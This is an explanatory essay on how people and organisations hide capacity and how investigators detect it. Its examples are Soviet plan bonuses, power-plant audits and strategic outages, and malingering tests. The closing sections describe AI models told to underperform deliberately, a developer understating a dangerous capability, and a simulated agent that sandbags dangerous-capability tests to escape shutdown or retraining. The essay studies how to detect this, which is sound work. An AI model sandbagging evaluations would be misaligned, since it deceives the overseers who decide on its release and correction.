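All of this assumes a manager who considers only the current bonus. Weitzman left the ratchet effect out of his mathematics because it was "very messy", though he thought the reform would weaken it. The planners were supposed to set each year's targets and rates at the start of a five-year plan and not change them, so a good result in the second year wouldn't lead to a higher target in the third.

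How much this helps depends on which years' output the planners use to set the next plan's targets. Take the plant that can produce 120 against a tentative target of 100, and suppose the planners will base the next five years' tentative target on output in the final year of this plan, with the bonus for meeting it still at 1,000. Declaring and producing the extra 20 units in that final year earns the manager 200 roubles but costs 200 in each of the next five years, so the manager will hide the extra capacity. If the planners use the average of all five years instead, showing the extra units in any one year raises the target by 4, which costs 40 roubles a year, or 200 over the next plan. The manager then breaks even, and one who expects to leave before the next plan should show everything.

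Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, studied a planner who makes no promises about the future, which they thought was the usual case. The planner deals for two years with a plant that may be strong or weak. In numbers that fit one of their examples, the planner pays 10 a unit. A strong plant then does best by producing 120 at a cost of 600, and a weak plant by producing 100 at a cost of 500. The planner can't tell which kind of plant it has and doesn't want a weak one to close, so it deducts a fixed 500 from the payment. A weak plant breaks even, while a strong one earns 1,200 − 600 − 500 = 100.

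If the strong plant copies the weak one and makes only 100 units, its costs fall to about 417 and it earns 83, which is 17 less than if it had not held back. But if it makes 120, the planner learns that it is strong and deducts 600 the following year, which leaves it with nothing. If it holds back and the planner takes it for a weak plant, it earns 100 in the second year. The plant therefore hides its capacity, because it gives up only 17 in the first year to earn 100 in the second.

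The planner can counter this with a higher bonus rate in the first year, because a strong plant that holds back then loses more. Suppose the plant values next year's money at 90% of this year's, and an extra unit is worth 10 to the planner after accounting for the cost of funding the bonus. The planner then needs a rate of about 23 to be certain that the strong plant will reveal itself. If the strong plant were twice as productive as the weak one instead of a fifth more productive, a rate of about 13 would be enough. In this model, smaller hidden reserves take a higher rate to bring out because the plant loses less by hiding them. At intermediate rates, the strong plant may sometimes hide its capacity and sometimes reveal it.

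Freixas and colleagues also found cases in which the planner does best to set terms that the weak plant can't meet, even though the planner would want both plants running if there were only one year. A strong plant can then pass for a weak one only by standing idle. This might be a sound way to deal with suppliers of spare parts, but it's a poor fit for hospitals because the weak ones would stand idle.

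They report, without giving the proof, that the ratchet effect also survives under the new Soviet bonus. A planner would do better by committing to a rule for revising the targets, since it could always commit to whatever it would have done anyway. They credit Bengt Holmström with showing that such a rule generally beats a target that never changes, despite the ratchet effect. But a planner's promise may not be believable, and a successor may not feel bound by it. It is also hard to write a rule that covers everything the planner might later learn.

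A ratchet doesn't always make managers hold back. In *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, Bain, Miller and colleagues (1987) studied a manager who receives a fixed bonus for reaching the target and more for exceeding it, while superiors adjust each new target to past results. They showed that such a manager produces below full potential only under certain conditions, contrary to the conventional view, and that planners can even use the ratchet to get managers to reveal how fast average capacity is growing. The five-year example suggests why the details matter, because the same manager hides 20 units or shows them depending on whether the planners look at one year or the average of five. An investigator who suspects people of holding back therefore has to find out how past results change their targets, and whether they expect to still be there when the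 new targets apply.

### What people do in experiments and in companies

In a laboratory experiment, unlike in a factory, the experimenter assigns the capacity and so knows when somebody is hiding it. Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, had Chinese students and managers play such a game. Players moved slowly towards the outcome in which strong firms pass for weak ones, but never fully reached it. Multiplying the stakes by five significantly increased strategic play at the start. Presenting the game in context, rather than abstractly, made the managers play more strategically but had little effect on the students.

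The managers' response to context is perhaps the most useful result for an investigator, because real managers seem to recognise a ratchet more readily when it resembles their work. An experiment in abstract terms may therefore understate how often experienced people hold back. However, the slow and incomplete learning suggests that people may hold back less than the theory predicts, since it assumes players who see the whole game at once. Fréchette, an economist at New York University who reviewed experiments on different groups of people, found that the direction of an effect usually carries over from one group to another, but its size may not. The experiments are therefore decent evidence that the ratchet effect exists, but a poor guide to how many megawatts it leads people to hide.

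Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, tested what happens when employers and workers have alternatives. Their experiment was based on a model of a relationship over several periods in which the worker knows something about his own ability that the firm doesn't. They saw substantial ratchet effects without competition, but competition nearly eliminated them. This makes sense, because a worker who has shown what he can do may move to another employer if the first one cuts his pay. But the drill operators Donald Roy worked beside presumably had some choice of employer in wartime and still held back, so competition may have less effect in a real labour market than in the laboratory. A power plant with only one grid connection can't leave, so this kind of competition wouldn't apply to it.

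Evidence from companies is more favourable. *The Ratchet Effect* (2024) used nine annual surveys, from 2011 to 2019, to test whether the ratchet effect weakens the incentives of senior managers and executives. According to the paper, earlier tests could find a ratchet effect where none existed. A better test is whether managers find their targets harder to reach after a good year, since a target can rise without becoming harder if the business has grown. In the surveys, managers perceived their targets as easier after performing well, especially where they had more private information about future results and where long-term commitments were more credible.

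These results don't contradict the laboratory results. Freixas and colleagues modeled a planner who can't commit, and the executives in the surveys appear to work for companies that at least partly can. The surveys measured perceived difficulty, though, and executives with long careers at one firm are in a different position from a shift crew whose foreman may be replaced next month. Trust may partly replace a formal commitment. Strategic Finance's *Reversing the Ratchet Effect* describes research by Jasmijn Bol and Jeremy Lill, who found that managers don't unfairly raise targets where they and their subordinates trust each other, and that employees then keep performing after they have met the current target. If so, a grid company that raises a plant's obligations the day after an honest declaration may get the 20 megawatts but never be told of any more.

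Little is known about how the bonus worked in Soviet factories. The reform was mandatory for every enterprise, but some were reportedly still converting to it when Weitzman wrote, and he called his version a fair idealisation of the real procedure. He mentions sporadic reports that some enterprises had trouble understanding or implementing it, and press accounts of planners unsure how strictly to apply the formula after unforeseen events. Soviet authorities had also adjusted earlier schemes to even out bonuses between enterprises. If they did that regularly, a manager who honestly declared 120 could see the extra 200 roubles go to somebody else, and would have no reason to declare it. Weitzman thought the scheme clever but reserved judgment until there was evidence from practice.

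Economists usually treat the enterprise as a single person, but Freixas and colleagues concede that a bonus's effect seems to depend crucially on how the firm distributes it. An owner may want to declare 120, while the crew, who would have to produce the extra 20 for no extra pay, make sure the plant never exceeds 100.

### Capacity that nobody gets to see

The bonus formula includes y, the actual output, so planners can't calculate the bonus until someone has observed it. In a factory that sells everything it makes, this happens in the ordinary course of business, but emergency capacity can go unobserved for years. A plant may need its full output on one evening in ten years, and a ward may never open its surge beds.

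If the planners never observe y, they can pay only the planned bonus, B₀ + β(T − T₀), which rises with every unit the manager declares. The scheme would then reward managers for overstating capacity. The plant that can produce 120 would earn 2,000 roubles by declaring 200.

Occasional tests can restore the balance, but they require larger penalties. Suppose the planners observe full output with probability q in any year, independently of what the manager declares, and apply α and γ only when they do. A manager who declares one unit too many gains β for certain and loses γ with probability q, so honesty requires γ to exceed β/q. If they test one year in twenty and β is 10, the penalty has to exceed 200 roubles a unit, compared with 10 when they test every year. For an uncertain manager to declare the median, the penalty has to be 393. Few owners would sign a contract with such a penalty, and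 a bankrupt owner couldn't pay it.

For a dangerous capability in an AI model, the harmful error is instead a figure that is too low. Suppose a developer saves 10 on safeguards for every point it takes off the declared score, and a regulator fines it 100 for every point by which the model later proves more capable than declared. A developer that cares only about these sums would declare a score it was 90% sure the model didn't exceed, since the chance of the truth being higher would then be 10/100, the ratio of the saving to the fine. But this assumes that the model's actual capability always comes to light. If there is only a one-in-ten chance of that, the expected fine can never be more than the saving, and the developer has no reason to declare anything above the lowest score it can get away with. To change that, the regulator would need a much larger fine or a much better chance of finding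 out.

Even regular observation can only show what a system does within its operating rules. If a plant's working limit is 110, its output never exceeds 110, and the manager earns most by declaring 110 even though the plant could deliver 120. Raising β won't change that. No planner would want to pay the crew to run the turbine at full load until it trips in order to discover that it fails at 130. The bonus can bring out capacity that people are allowed to use and have been holding back, but it can't show how much margin there is above the working limit.

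## Testing capacity directly and checking declared faults

A power plant's output is fairly easy to observe, because it runs through a meter and a grid company can order the plant to full load on an ordinary weekday. The safety of the grid depends on knowing how much plants can produce, so the companies that run the large American grids have detailed rules for testing it. The tests are good at catching owners who promise more than their plants can deliver, but an owner who understates a plant's capacity can usually pass.

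### How a capability test works

ISO New England runs the grid and the electricity market in six US states. Its *Market Rule 1* (2025) describes its tests of power plants, called claimed capability audits. An establishing audit sets or changes a plant's claimed capability, and a seasonal audit checks that the plant still performs in summer or winter conditions. ISO New England can also order an audit itself.

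| | Establishing audit | Seasonal audit | Audit ordered by ISO New England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The owner, or ISO New England for a new plant | The owner | ISO New England |
| Notice | Unannounced, within five business days of the request | The owner picks the hours, and may do so afterwards | At any time |
| Hours at full output, steam or combined-cycle plant | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Hours at full output, simple gas turbine | 1 | 1 | 1 |

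(A combined-cycle plant uses the hot exhaust of a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine as well.)

For an establishing audit or an audit it initiates itself, ISO New England tells the crew that the plant is being audited and instructs them to raise output to its high operating limit. Measurement starts at the first full hour after the plant has had time to reach that limit. ISO New England then averages the net output recorded by the revenue meters, which also determine what the owner earns, and corrects the result for temperature if the plant is gas-fired. The plant's claimed capability is the lower of its establishing and seasonal audit results.

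The seasonal audit gives the most help to an owner who wants a low result, because the owner can run the plant as usual and has up to five business days afterward to choose which stretch of hours to submit. If the plant averaged 120, 118 and 106 megawatts on three hot afternoons, the owner can submit the 106. A surprise audit takes that choice away, but the lower figure counts, so a surprise result of 120 would leave the claimed capability at 106 unless it also served as the seasonal audit. This rule is sensible for a company that pays for capacity and wants to avoid paying for too much. An investigator who suspects understatement should use the highest output the plant has sustained.

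A surprise test also gives the owner less time to let the filters get dirty or find a reason to postpone. The crew still know they are being tested, though, and can hold back. A long test gives them more chances to do so because the result is an average, so three hours at 120 and one at 80 come to 110. But a one-hour test may miss overheating that would genuinely reduce the output of a plant that has to run all evening. Fixing the number of hours in advance at least prevents the owner from choosing the length that gives the result they want. The revenue meter is probably the hardest part to manipulate, because an owner who makes it read low also earns less whenever the plant sells electricity.

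When a plant has several units, testing them separately can overstate what they produce together. Two units that each reach 60 megawatts alone may manage only 110 together, so an investigator who adds up their separate results would wrongly conclude that the owner was hiding 10 megawatts. PJM (2026), which runs the grid from New Jersey to northern Illinois, reserves the right in a draft revision of its testing manual to make owners test units simultaneously if, for example, they share cooling water. It can do this at up to ten plants each summer and has to notify the owners by 15 April.

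### What a poor result costs

If a plant owner in New England doesn't submit a seasonal audit on time, the owner gets a value of zero for that season. If an audit shows that an owner has been offering more output than the plant can deliver, ISO New England limits the offers to what the audit supports until the owner has fixed the problem and passed another test. If a plant falls short after its declared capacity is increased, PJM requires it to lower the figure by the shortfall. Since the 2025/2026 delivery year, PJM has based its penalties for a failed test on how far the plant falls short of the capacity committed for each day, according to energy lawyer Multer's commentary *PJM Capacity Market Reforms Shake Up Resource Accreditation*.

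None of this costs an owner anything if it declares 100 megawatts, sells 100 and delivers 100. PJM requires a special test when an owner wants to raise the declared figure, but a plant that can produce 120 easily passes an ordinary test at 100. To find the other 20 megawatts, the grid company has to ask for more than the declared figure or find an hour when the plant exceeded it. ISO New England's rules allow it to check a plant's stated maximum against past performance, by random sampling or continual monitoring. Such a check would reveal the plant's reading of 108 last August, even though that reading didn't come from a formal test.

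### Correcting for temperature

To allow for the power that gas turbines lose in hot weather, ISO New England converts their results and those of combined-cycle plants to standard temperatures of 90°F in summer and 20°F in winter. Suppose the plant that ran at 108 megawatts is a gas turbine, the temperature that afternoon was 100°F, and output falls by 0.4% of its 90-degree level for each degree above 90. (That slope is an assumption, and a real correction would use the curve for the particular turbine.) The corrected figure is then

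output at 90°F = 108 / (1 − 0.004 × 10) = 108 / 0.96 = 112.5 megawatts

An owner who chose the hottest afternoon to get a low result gains nothing from the heat, because the correction adds back the 4.5 megawatts. But the dirty filters still lower the corrected result. The result will also be too low if the curve understates how much output the turbine loses in the heat. If this turbine really loses 0.6% per degree, the corrected figure should be 108/0.94, or about 115, which is more than 2 megawatts higher. The investigator should find out who supplied the curve and check it against the plant's output on days of different temperatures.

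The correction also assumes that the turbine was running at full output. On an 80-degree day, a crew that stops at the working limit of 110 gets a corrected figure of 110/1.04, or about 106. On a 70-degree day, the same 110 becomes 102. An owner with a fixed working limit can therefore get a lower figure by testing in cool weather, when the turbine has the most unused capacity. ISO New England limits this by normally requiring that a summer audit either average at least 80°F or take place in a test window that it opens based on the weather forecast. PJM corrects to the average conditions at the site during the region's summer peaks over the last 15 years. For steam plants with dry cooling, it calls for test temperatures within 20°F of that average.

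Humidity and air pressure also affect output. When ISO New England orders an audit, it adjusts for them only if the owner submits the data for both that audit and the previous establishing audit, so an owner who wants a low figure can withhold the data when the adjustment would raise the result. The region's external market monitor, Potomac Economics (2025), has compared humidity and pressure during summer audits with conditions in the hours of highest demand. An investigator can do the same for a single plant, because a result from unusual weather may be a poor guide to what the plant can produce on the evening when the grid needs the power.

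### Why an owner might declare a fault

A test can't measure a plant that isn't running, and an owner can report a leaking boiler tube and take the plant off the market on the morning of an audit or a cold snap. Grid companies have rules for the simplest case, in which the plant is unavailable for the whole test period. In PJM, a plant with a fault that lasts that long still has to demonstrate its capability at another time in the season. In New England, a plant on an approved planned outage during every hour hot enough for the summer audit gets a value of zero and has to test on the next suitable day. But a later test can't show whether the repair was necessary, only what the plant can do after it, and by then the owner may already have made money from a shortage during the outage.

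Consider an owner with two plants. A hydroelectric plant produces 400 megawatts at a cost of $10 per megawatt-hour, and an oil plant produces 100 at a cost of $70. Electricity sells at $80. With both plants running, the hourly profit is

400 × (80 − 10) + 100 × (80 − 70) = $29,000

Now the owner reports a fault at the oil plant. Somebody else has to start a more expensive plant to replace it, and the price rises to $90. The hourly profit becomes

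400 × (90 − 10) = $32,000

The owner earns $3,000 more by selling a fifth less electricity. The oil plant was earning only $1,000 an hour, so a price rise of $2.50 would have been enough to break even. A false fault at the hydroelectric plant would lose the owner money unless the price reached $360, because below that the oil plant alone would earn less than both plants had. If owners invent faults, they will probably do so mostly at expensive plants that run when demand is high, and only if they have other plants that would benefit from the higher price.

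Missing capacity raises prices most at those times. On a quiet night, a grid has plenty of cheap plants to spare, and losing 100 megawatts hardly matters. On a cold evening, the next plant in line may cost several times as much. An owner could also withhold the oil plant by asking a very high price for its output, but anyone comparing the owner's daily bids would notice. If the owner declares a fault instead, investigators can't easily show from the bids alone that the technical explanation is false.

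Penalties can discourage owners from declaring false faults. PJM charges plants that fail to deliver during an emergency, but Multer reports that it has lowered the maximum charge for a year to one and a half times the price set in its capacity auction. At the 2022/2023 prices he gives, that would be about $27,000 per megawatt, down from about $135,000 under the old limit. PJM lowered the limit because owners might stop offering capacity if one bad day could cost them more than seven years of capacity payments. That concern is fair, but the lower limit also makes a well-timed fault cheaper. Another reform does work against false faults. PJM now adjusts each plant's capacity rating by its actual performance since 2012 instead of relying on outages that owners report themselves. The old method also treated a fault during an emergency like one at any other time.

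### Failure reports and prices in Sweden

Power companies on Nord Pool, the Nordic electricity exchange, have to publish an "Urgent Market Message" when production changes by more than 100 megawatts for more than an hour. Fogelberg and Lazarczyk (2014), in *Strategic withholding through production failures*, collected all such messages about unplanned failures affecting Sweden in 2011 and 2012. Of the 1,327 messages, 464 announced new failures and 863 were follow-ups. Hydroelectric plants accounted for 618 of the messages, nuclear plants for 341, gas plants for 99 and oil plants for 75.

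Purely technical failures shouldn't depend directly on the price of electricity, but prices and real breakdowns can still rise together. Hot or cold weather raises demand and strains equipment, and high prices encourage owners to run their plants harder.

Fogelberg and Lazarczyk used an instrumental variable to get around this. An instrumental variable is something that moves the suspected cause but affects the outcome in no other way. They chose temperature, because much Swedish heating is electric and cold weather raises the price. The method has two stages:

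log(price) = a + b × temperature + controls

log(1 + failure messages) = c + d × predicted log(price) + controls

The first stage estimates how much of each day's price the temperature explains. Each additional degree Celsius of cold raised the price by roughly 5%. The second stage tests whether the frequency of failure messages varies with that predicted price, which excludes price changes from other causes, such as owners' bidding strategies. The controls were the day of the week and the total electricity that producers had planned to generate that day. If d is above zero, failure messages become more frequent when cold weather makes electricity expensive.

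| Effect of price on failure messages (d) | All messages | New failures | Follow-ups | All messages, without the instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 0.158 | 0.099 | 0.105 | 0.056 |
| Gas | 0.134 | 0.058 | 0.108 | 0.065 |
| Nuclear | −0.005 | 0.010 | −0.011 | −0.096 |
| Hydroelectric | −0.009 | 0.016 | 0.001 | −0.070 |
| All fuels | 0.282 | 0.193 | 0.226 | −0.016 |

The effects for oil and gas are statistically significant in every column, though without the instrument they are no more than half as large. With the instrument, the effects for nuclear and hydroelectric plants are close to zero, as the two-plant example would suggest. For all fuels together, the effect appears only with the instrument, possibly because owners take better care of their machines when prices are high, which would hide false faults in the raw numbers. The overall result is therefore less robust than the oil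 and gas results, because it depends heavily on whether temperature is a good instrument.

Follow-up messages matter because operators can prolong a real fault. A follow-up often means that a repair is taking longer or that the fault has grown, but Fogelberg and Lazarczyk mention anecdotal evidence that British generators sometimes prolonged outages to collect higher capacity payments. They conclude that price affects how long a failure lasts more than whether it is announced. The difference is considerable for gas, but the two effects are almost the same for oil. An investigator should still compare repair times, since keeping a broken plant shut for two extra days requires much less fabrication than inventing a fault in a working one.

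In the version published in 2019, which used both temperature and precipitation as instruments, Fogelberg and Lazarczyk report that a price rise of one euro increased reported failures by 5.2% for gas plants and 6.3% for oil plants. At that rate, a rise of 15 euros would nearly double the number of oil failures. These effects look far larger than those in the table mostly because the units differ. The earlier version added one to each day's count before taking logarithms, and most days had no oil messages. A rise of one euro from the average price of 40 is 2.5%, which by the earlier estimate adds about 0.004 oil messages a day, or nearly 4% of the daily average of 0.10. Doubling that average would still mean only about one message every five days.

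### What doubt remains

Temperature is a valid instrument only if it affects failures through the price alone, but cold can also cause failures directly, for example by freezing a pipe. Fogelberg and Lazarczyk reply that Nordic power plants are built for cold weather, that temperatures in those two years were not unusual for the region, and that they could remove messages that blamed the weather. These points answer the objection reasonably well, although the third relies on explanations written by the companies whose honesty is in question.

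Heavy use is harder to rule out. Oil plants stand idle for much of the year and start up when it gets cold, and a plant is more likely to break down when it's running. If an oil plant runs for ten days in a mild month and twenty in a cold one, its breakdowns should roughly double even if the owner is honest. Of the 75 oil messages, 56 came in the heating season, which covered 333 of the 731 days. The controls include total planned production but not how long the oil plants ran. Nuclear plants run in all seasons, so price should have little effect on their failures under this explanation too. Adding precipitation as an instrument doesn't fully solve this, because a dry year leaves less water for hydroelectric plants and makes oil plants run more. A count of failures per hour of operation would be a much better test.

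Another way to separate motive from wear is to find something that changes only the motive. Stalhok and Orneus (2023) looked at wind power. An owner whose wind turbines are producing a lot has more electricity to sell and gains more from a higher price. When everybody's turbines are producing a lot, electricity is plentiful and one false fault has less effect on the price. Stalhok and Orneus found that a producer's own wind power increased its reported failures, while wind power across the market decreased them. Ordinary wear doesn't readily explain this, since the wear on an oil plant's pumps doesn't depend on who owns the nearby wind turbines. The study is only a student thesis, but its design addresses the heavy-use objection more directly than the temperature study does.

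Bergler, Heim and Hüschelrath (2017) compared failures in Germany and Austria that could have been strategic with failures that could not. Cold and heavy use should affect both kinds, so if only the potentially strategic failures increase with the price, weather is a poor explanation, unless it affects one kind more than the other. *Strategic Reneging in Sequential Imperfect Markets* (Benatia and Billette de Villemeur, 2022) cites this work and the Swedish study as evidence that owners in Europe have timed "emergency" outages for periods when supplies were tight.

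### The TransAlta case

Benatia and Billette de Villemeur studied the Canadian province of Alberta, where a regulator had already investigated one company, TransAlta, in detail. When Alberta opened its electricity industry to competition, it made the large producers sell the output of many plants under contracts of up to 20 years. TransAlta still owned and ran its plants, but the buyers sold the electricity. If a plant fell short of its agreed availability, TransAlta had to pay the buyer for the missing capacity at the average market price over 30 days.

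That penalty was too small to deter shutdowns when they would raise the price sharply. Suppose the average price is $50 per megawatt-hour, and TransAlta shuts down 300 contracted megawatts for an hour, raising the price by $300. It pays the buyer 300 × 50 = $15,000. If it has another 200 megawatts to sell at market prices, those earn an extra 200 × 300 = $60,000. TransAlta didn't have the right to sell the contracted plants' output, so it couldn't withhold that output by asking a high price, but it ran the plants and could shut them down.

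Alberta's Market Surveillance Administrator accused TransAlta of doing this several times between November 2010 and February 2011, and in 2015 the Alberta Utilities Commission ruled against the company. Benatia and Billette de Villemeur write that the commission's evidence makes clear that TransAlta's traders worked with plant operators to time outages, as part of a strategy that also covered its trades on the spot and forward markets. The strategy included wind farms under similar contracts, which cut their output when the wind was strong.

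Benatia and Billette de Villemeur then estimated what the outages had cost. Using hourly bids and production from November 2008 to August 2011, they trained a statistical model to predict what each company would have offered without the outages. They used the predicted bids to calculate a price for each hour and compared it with the actual price. They estimate that TransAlta gained up to $67 million in revenue, and that the cost of Alberta's electricity rose by as much as $600 million, or 17%. At these upper figures, customers paid about nine dollars for every dollar TransAlta gained, because a higher price also benefits competitors who have done nothing wrong. The estimates depend on the predicted bids, which nobody can check directly. The researchers also chose this case because regulators had already investigated it, so the estimates are little evidence of how common such outages are elsewhere.

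### From a pattern to proof against one owner

Suppose a group of oil plants reports ten faults in an ordinary month and twenty in a month of high prices, and a good study shows that the price caused the increase. Ten of the twenty faults are then probably ordinary breakdowns, but the count doesn't show which ten. A regulator who fined all the owners would punish many honest ones. The Swedish results justify looking harder at oil and gas plants on days when prices are high, but they don't show which reports are false.

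To judge a particular owner, the investigator needs evidence about the specific fault and the owner's decision. In the TransAlta case, that evidence was the cooperation between traders and plant operators. Fogelberg and Lazarczyk quote an intercepted conversation from June 2000, during the California electricity crisis, in which a trader at the power company Reliant says, "We decided the prices were too low... so we shut down." Such admissions are rare, so the investigator more often has to examine the broken part and compare the time of the fault with the repair orders and the messages between the trading desk and the control room.

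Bids can also help show whether a declared fault is real. Benatia and Billette de Villemeur found that TransAlta's bids shifted during the outages in ways that fitted a plan to profit from them, and they argue that such shifts can alert regulators early and support a prosecution. However, an owner with a real fault also learns of it before competitors do and may change its bids at once. A bid that changed before the supposed breakdown would separate the two cases, but the two researchers couldn't check for this because their data contained only the final bids for each hour. A regulator who can obtain every bid revision and its time should compare them with the control-room log.

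## Telling deliberate failure from real inability

Alberta's regulators could rule against TransAlta because they had evidence of what its traders and plant operators had arranged. Often an investigator has only a poor result and the word of whoever produced it. When a person or an AI model is answering questions, the answers can help show whether the failure was deliberate, because someone who fails on purpose may make different mistakes from someone who can't do the task. Psychologists have relied on this for decades when they examine patients who may be exaggerating an injury. They use validity tests to check whether a patient is trying rather than how able the patient is.

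### Scoring worse than a guesser

Suppose a patient claims that a head injury has left him unable to remember anything new, and he will receive compensation if a psychologist agrees. She shows him 50 pictures, then 50 pairs that each contain one of those pictures and a new one. For each pair, he must point to the picture he has seen before, guessing if necessary. Psychologists call this a forced-choice test. Someone with no memory of the pictures would get about 25 right, but this patient gets 17.

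The probability that a guesser gets 17 or fewer is

P = [C(50,0) + C(50,1) + … + C(50,17)] / 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.016

where C(50,k) is the number of ways to get exactly k answers right out of 50. Only about one guesser in 60 would do this badly. More likely, the patient recognised many of the pictures and pointed to the other one. Scoring well below chance takes more memory than scoring at chance, because nobody can reliably avoid the right answer without knowing what it is.

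A score far below chance is better evidence that the patient knows the answers than that he is failing on purpose. A patient who misheard the instructions and pointed to the new picture every time would also score that low, so the psychologist should repeat the instructions and test him again.

*Below-Chance Blindness*, the 2026 pilot in which Jon-Paul Cacioli applied the method to AI models, notes that scores this low are rare even among people who exaggerate on purpose. A faker only needs to look impaired, and a score of 30 does that without falling below chance. If he recognises every picture, he has to give 33 wrong answers to get down to 17. If he has a 60% chance of answering each pair wrongly, he will average 20 right answers and score 17 or lower only about 24% of the time, so the test would miss about three such fakers in four. A longer test would catch more of them. With 200 pairs,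 a score of 84 or lower is about as unlikely for a guesser as 17 or lower out of 50, but this faker would score that low about 74% of the time.

### Easy tests with a cut-off

Because most fakers stay above chance, clinicians also use tests that look demanding but are so easy that people with real injuries normally pass them. They choose a cut-off that hardly any injured patient falls below. For example, if 98 out of 100 brain-injured patients get at least 45 of 50 pictures right, the cut-off could be 45. A man who gets 30 right would then fail, even though he scored above chance.

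A failed easy test is weaker evidence than a score below chance. The figure of 0.016 follows from arithmetic alone, but a cut-off is reliable only if the comparison group resembles the person tested. If the man has dementia and the comparison patients didn't, he may have scored 30 while doing his best. Clinicians therefore combine several tests. If honest patients fail each of two tests 5% of the time, independently, only one in 400 will fail both. But a patient who fails one test because he is exhausted will probably fail the other too, so the real false-alarm rate is likely to be higher.

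*Diagnostic accuracy of tablet-based software for the detection of concussion* (Yang, Flores and colleagues, 2017) evaluates BrainCheck, a set of short tablet tasks that includes an easy test of this kind. The person moves a slider until two circles look the same size. Concussed and healthy people did about equally well, so the researchers concluded that a very bad result presumably means the person is failing deliberately. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes BrainCheck, and the study had only 30 concussed patients. If 5% of concussed people failed the task despite trying, a group of 30 would have about a one in five chance of including none of them.

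### Athletes who fail their baseline test

Many American sports teams test players' memory and reaction times before the season. After a suspected concussion, the player takes the test again, and medical staff compare the two results. A player who doesn't want to miss games can do badly on the first test on purpose, for example by scoring 70 on a memory task when they could score 90. If a concussion later lowers their score to 72, they look unharmed and may go back on the field with an injured brain. Peyton Manning, then one of American football's best-known quarterbacks, claimed to have done this in 2011, according to The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute.

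The most widely used test of this kind is ImPACT, which takes about 25 minutes on a computer. It includes easy tests with cut-offs, and it marks a baseline as invalid if any of five results is too poor, such as remembering less than 69% of a list of words.

Researchers have tested how well this works by asking volunteers to fail on purpose. In a 2012 study by Erdal, student athletes tried to do badly without any advice on how to avoid detection. The Hastings Center reports that 11% succeeded without being detected. *Sandbagging Baseline Test Performance on ImPACT, Without Detection* (Schatz and Glatts, 2013) compared people who did their best with two groups of fakers, one coached and one not. ImPACT missed 35% of the coached fakers and 30% of the others. A forced-choice measure in the word-memory section caught all the coached fakers and 95% of the others, according to the youth sports website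 MomsTeam.

In more recent research, about half of fakers escape detection. *Sports Concussions and Sandbagging*, from the test's maker, ImPACT, claims that the built-in checks flag a large majority of cases. The figure for real athletes could be higher or lower than any of these. Volunteers have no season to lose and may not try hard to avoid detection, while athletes who do care may have taken the test several times before. A high detection rate also means little without the rate of false alarms, since a test that flagged everyone would catch every faker.

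### Honest athletes who fail

A validity test can flag people who are trying their best. *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder as a Mediating Variable for Invalid Baseline Profiles* (Petrossian, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) examined the ImPACT baselines of 39,140 American college athletes and military cadets. ImPACT marked 672 of the baselines (1.7%) as invalid. About 3.7% of participants who reported a diagnosis of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) had an invalid baseline, compared with 1.6% of everyone else. The difference remained after Petrossian and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, race, sport, mouthguard use and earlier concussions.

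Four of the five checks involve planning and self-control, which ADHD can impair, so honest difficulty is a reasonable explanation. Petrossian and colleagues concede that sandbagging is another. They relied on participants' own reports of the diagnosis and measured effort only through the checks themselves. Football players also had more than 40% lower odds of a valid baseline. That could mean players in a sport with many concussions have more to hide, but the data can't show whether they do.

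ADHD accounts for only a small part of the invalid results. At the rates above, about 65 of the 672 came from people who reported ADHD, and just under 30 of those would have occurred even if their rate had matched everyone else's. The remaining invalid results could come from sandbagging, fatigue, "horseplay", misread instructions or confusing left with right, which the test's manual lists as common causes.

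The same figures give a rough upper limit on how many people in this group sandbagged. If ImPACT detects about 65% of fakers, as it did with the coached volunteers, and every invalid result was deliberate, then about 2.6% of the participants were sandbagging. If it detects only half, the figure is 3.4%. The share could be higher only if real athletes are better at avoiding detection than the volunteers were.

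An honest athlete who fails the validity check may have to retake the baseline test and may fail again for the same reason. Without a usable baseline, medical staff have to rely more on what the athlete tells them after an injury, which could lead to the athlete returning to play too soon. Petrossian and colleagues suggest separate cut-offs for people with a confirmed diagnosis. This would reduce false alarms but also give athletes with ADHD more room to underperform on purpose. Trainers could also check validity more often. Petrossian and colleagues cite a survey in which 94.7% of athletic trainers gave baseline tests, but only 51.9% examined the results for validity.

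### Below-chance tests on AI models

A language model can take a forced-choice test too. For *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli gave three small models 500 questions in each of four subjects: physics, law, psychology and economics. Each question had ten options, so random guessing would get 10% right. The models answered every question under four kinds of instruction, one of which told them to underperform deliberately, for a total of 24,000 answers. Under that instruction, all 12 combinations of model and subject scored above chance, the lowest at 15.6%.

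Two of the models, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi, largely ignored the instruction to do badly. They gave the same answer as before to between 61% and 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Meta's Llama changed its answers, but mostly by choosing options E and F far more often, regardless of the question. This raised its accuracy by 33 percentage points on physics questions whose right answer was E.

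A more precise instruction did produce scores below chance. When Cacioli told the models to choose the option least likely to be correct, Qwen got only 2.4% of the economics questions right. It could hardly have avoided so many right answers without some information about which they were. If a model doesn't score below chance, then, we can't conclude much about whether it is holding back, because a model can underperform without finding the right answers and avoiding them.

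With ten options, the test also needs more questions. A guesser gets about 5 right out of 50, which leaves little room to score below chance. The probability of a guesser scoring 1 or 0 is about 0.034, so even that score is weaker evidence than 17 out of 50 on a two-choice test. Cacioli's 500 questions per subject were enough to detect a score of 6% or lower, so his result can't be due to too few questions. It may be due to the size of the models, since a larger model could follow the instruction more closely and avoid right answers.

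Cacioli suggests looking at which options a model chooses instead. This would have revealed Llama's shift towards E and F at once. An investigator could also reorder the options, which Cacioli didn't do, and see whether the model's choice follows the content or stays in the same position. But honest models favour certain positions too, especially when they are unsure. Llama's shift was easy to see because Cacioli had its ordinary answers for comparison, whereas an investigator who suspects a model has always held back has no such answers.

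### A statistical test on a series of scores

When a model takes many tests in a row, the order of its scores may also be evidence of whether it is failing on purpose. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, using a simulated agent that takes 50 tests of dangerous ability. More dangerous answers score higher, and the agent's goal is to score as many points as it can. If its running total reaches a threshold, the evaluators shut it down or retrain it. Otherwise, they release it, and it can keep scoring points without supervision. On each test, the agent chooses one of five actions, whose average scores range from 2.4 to 78.4.

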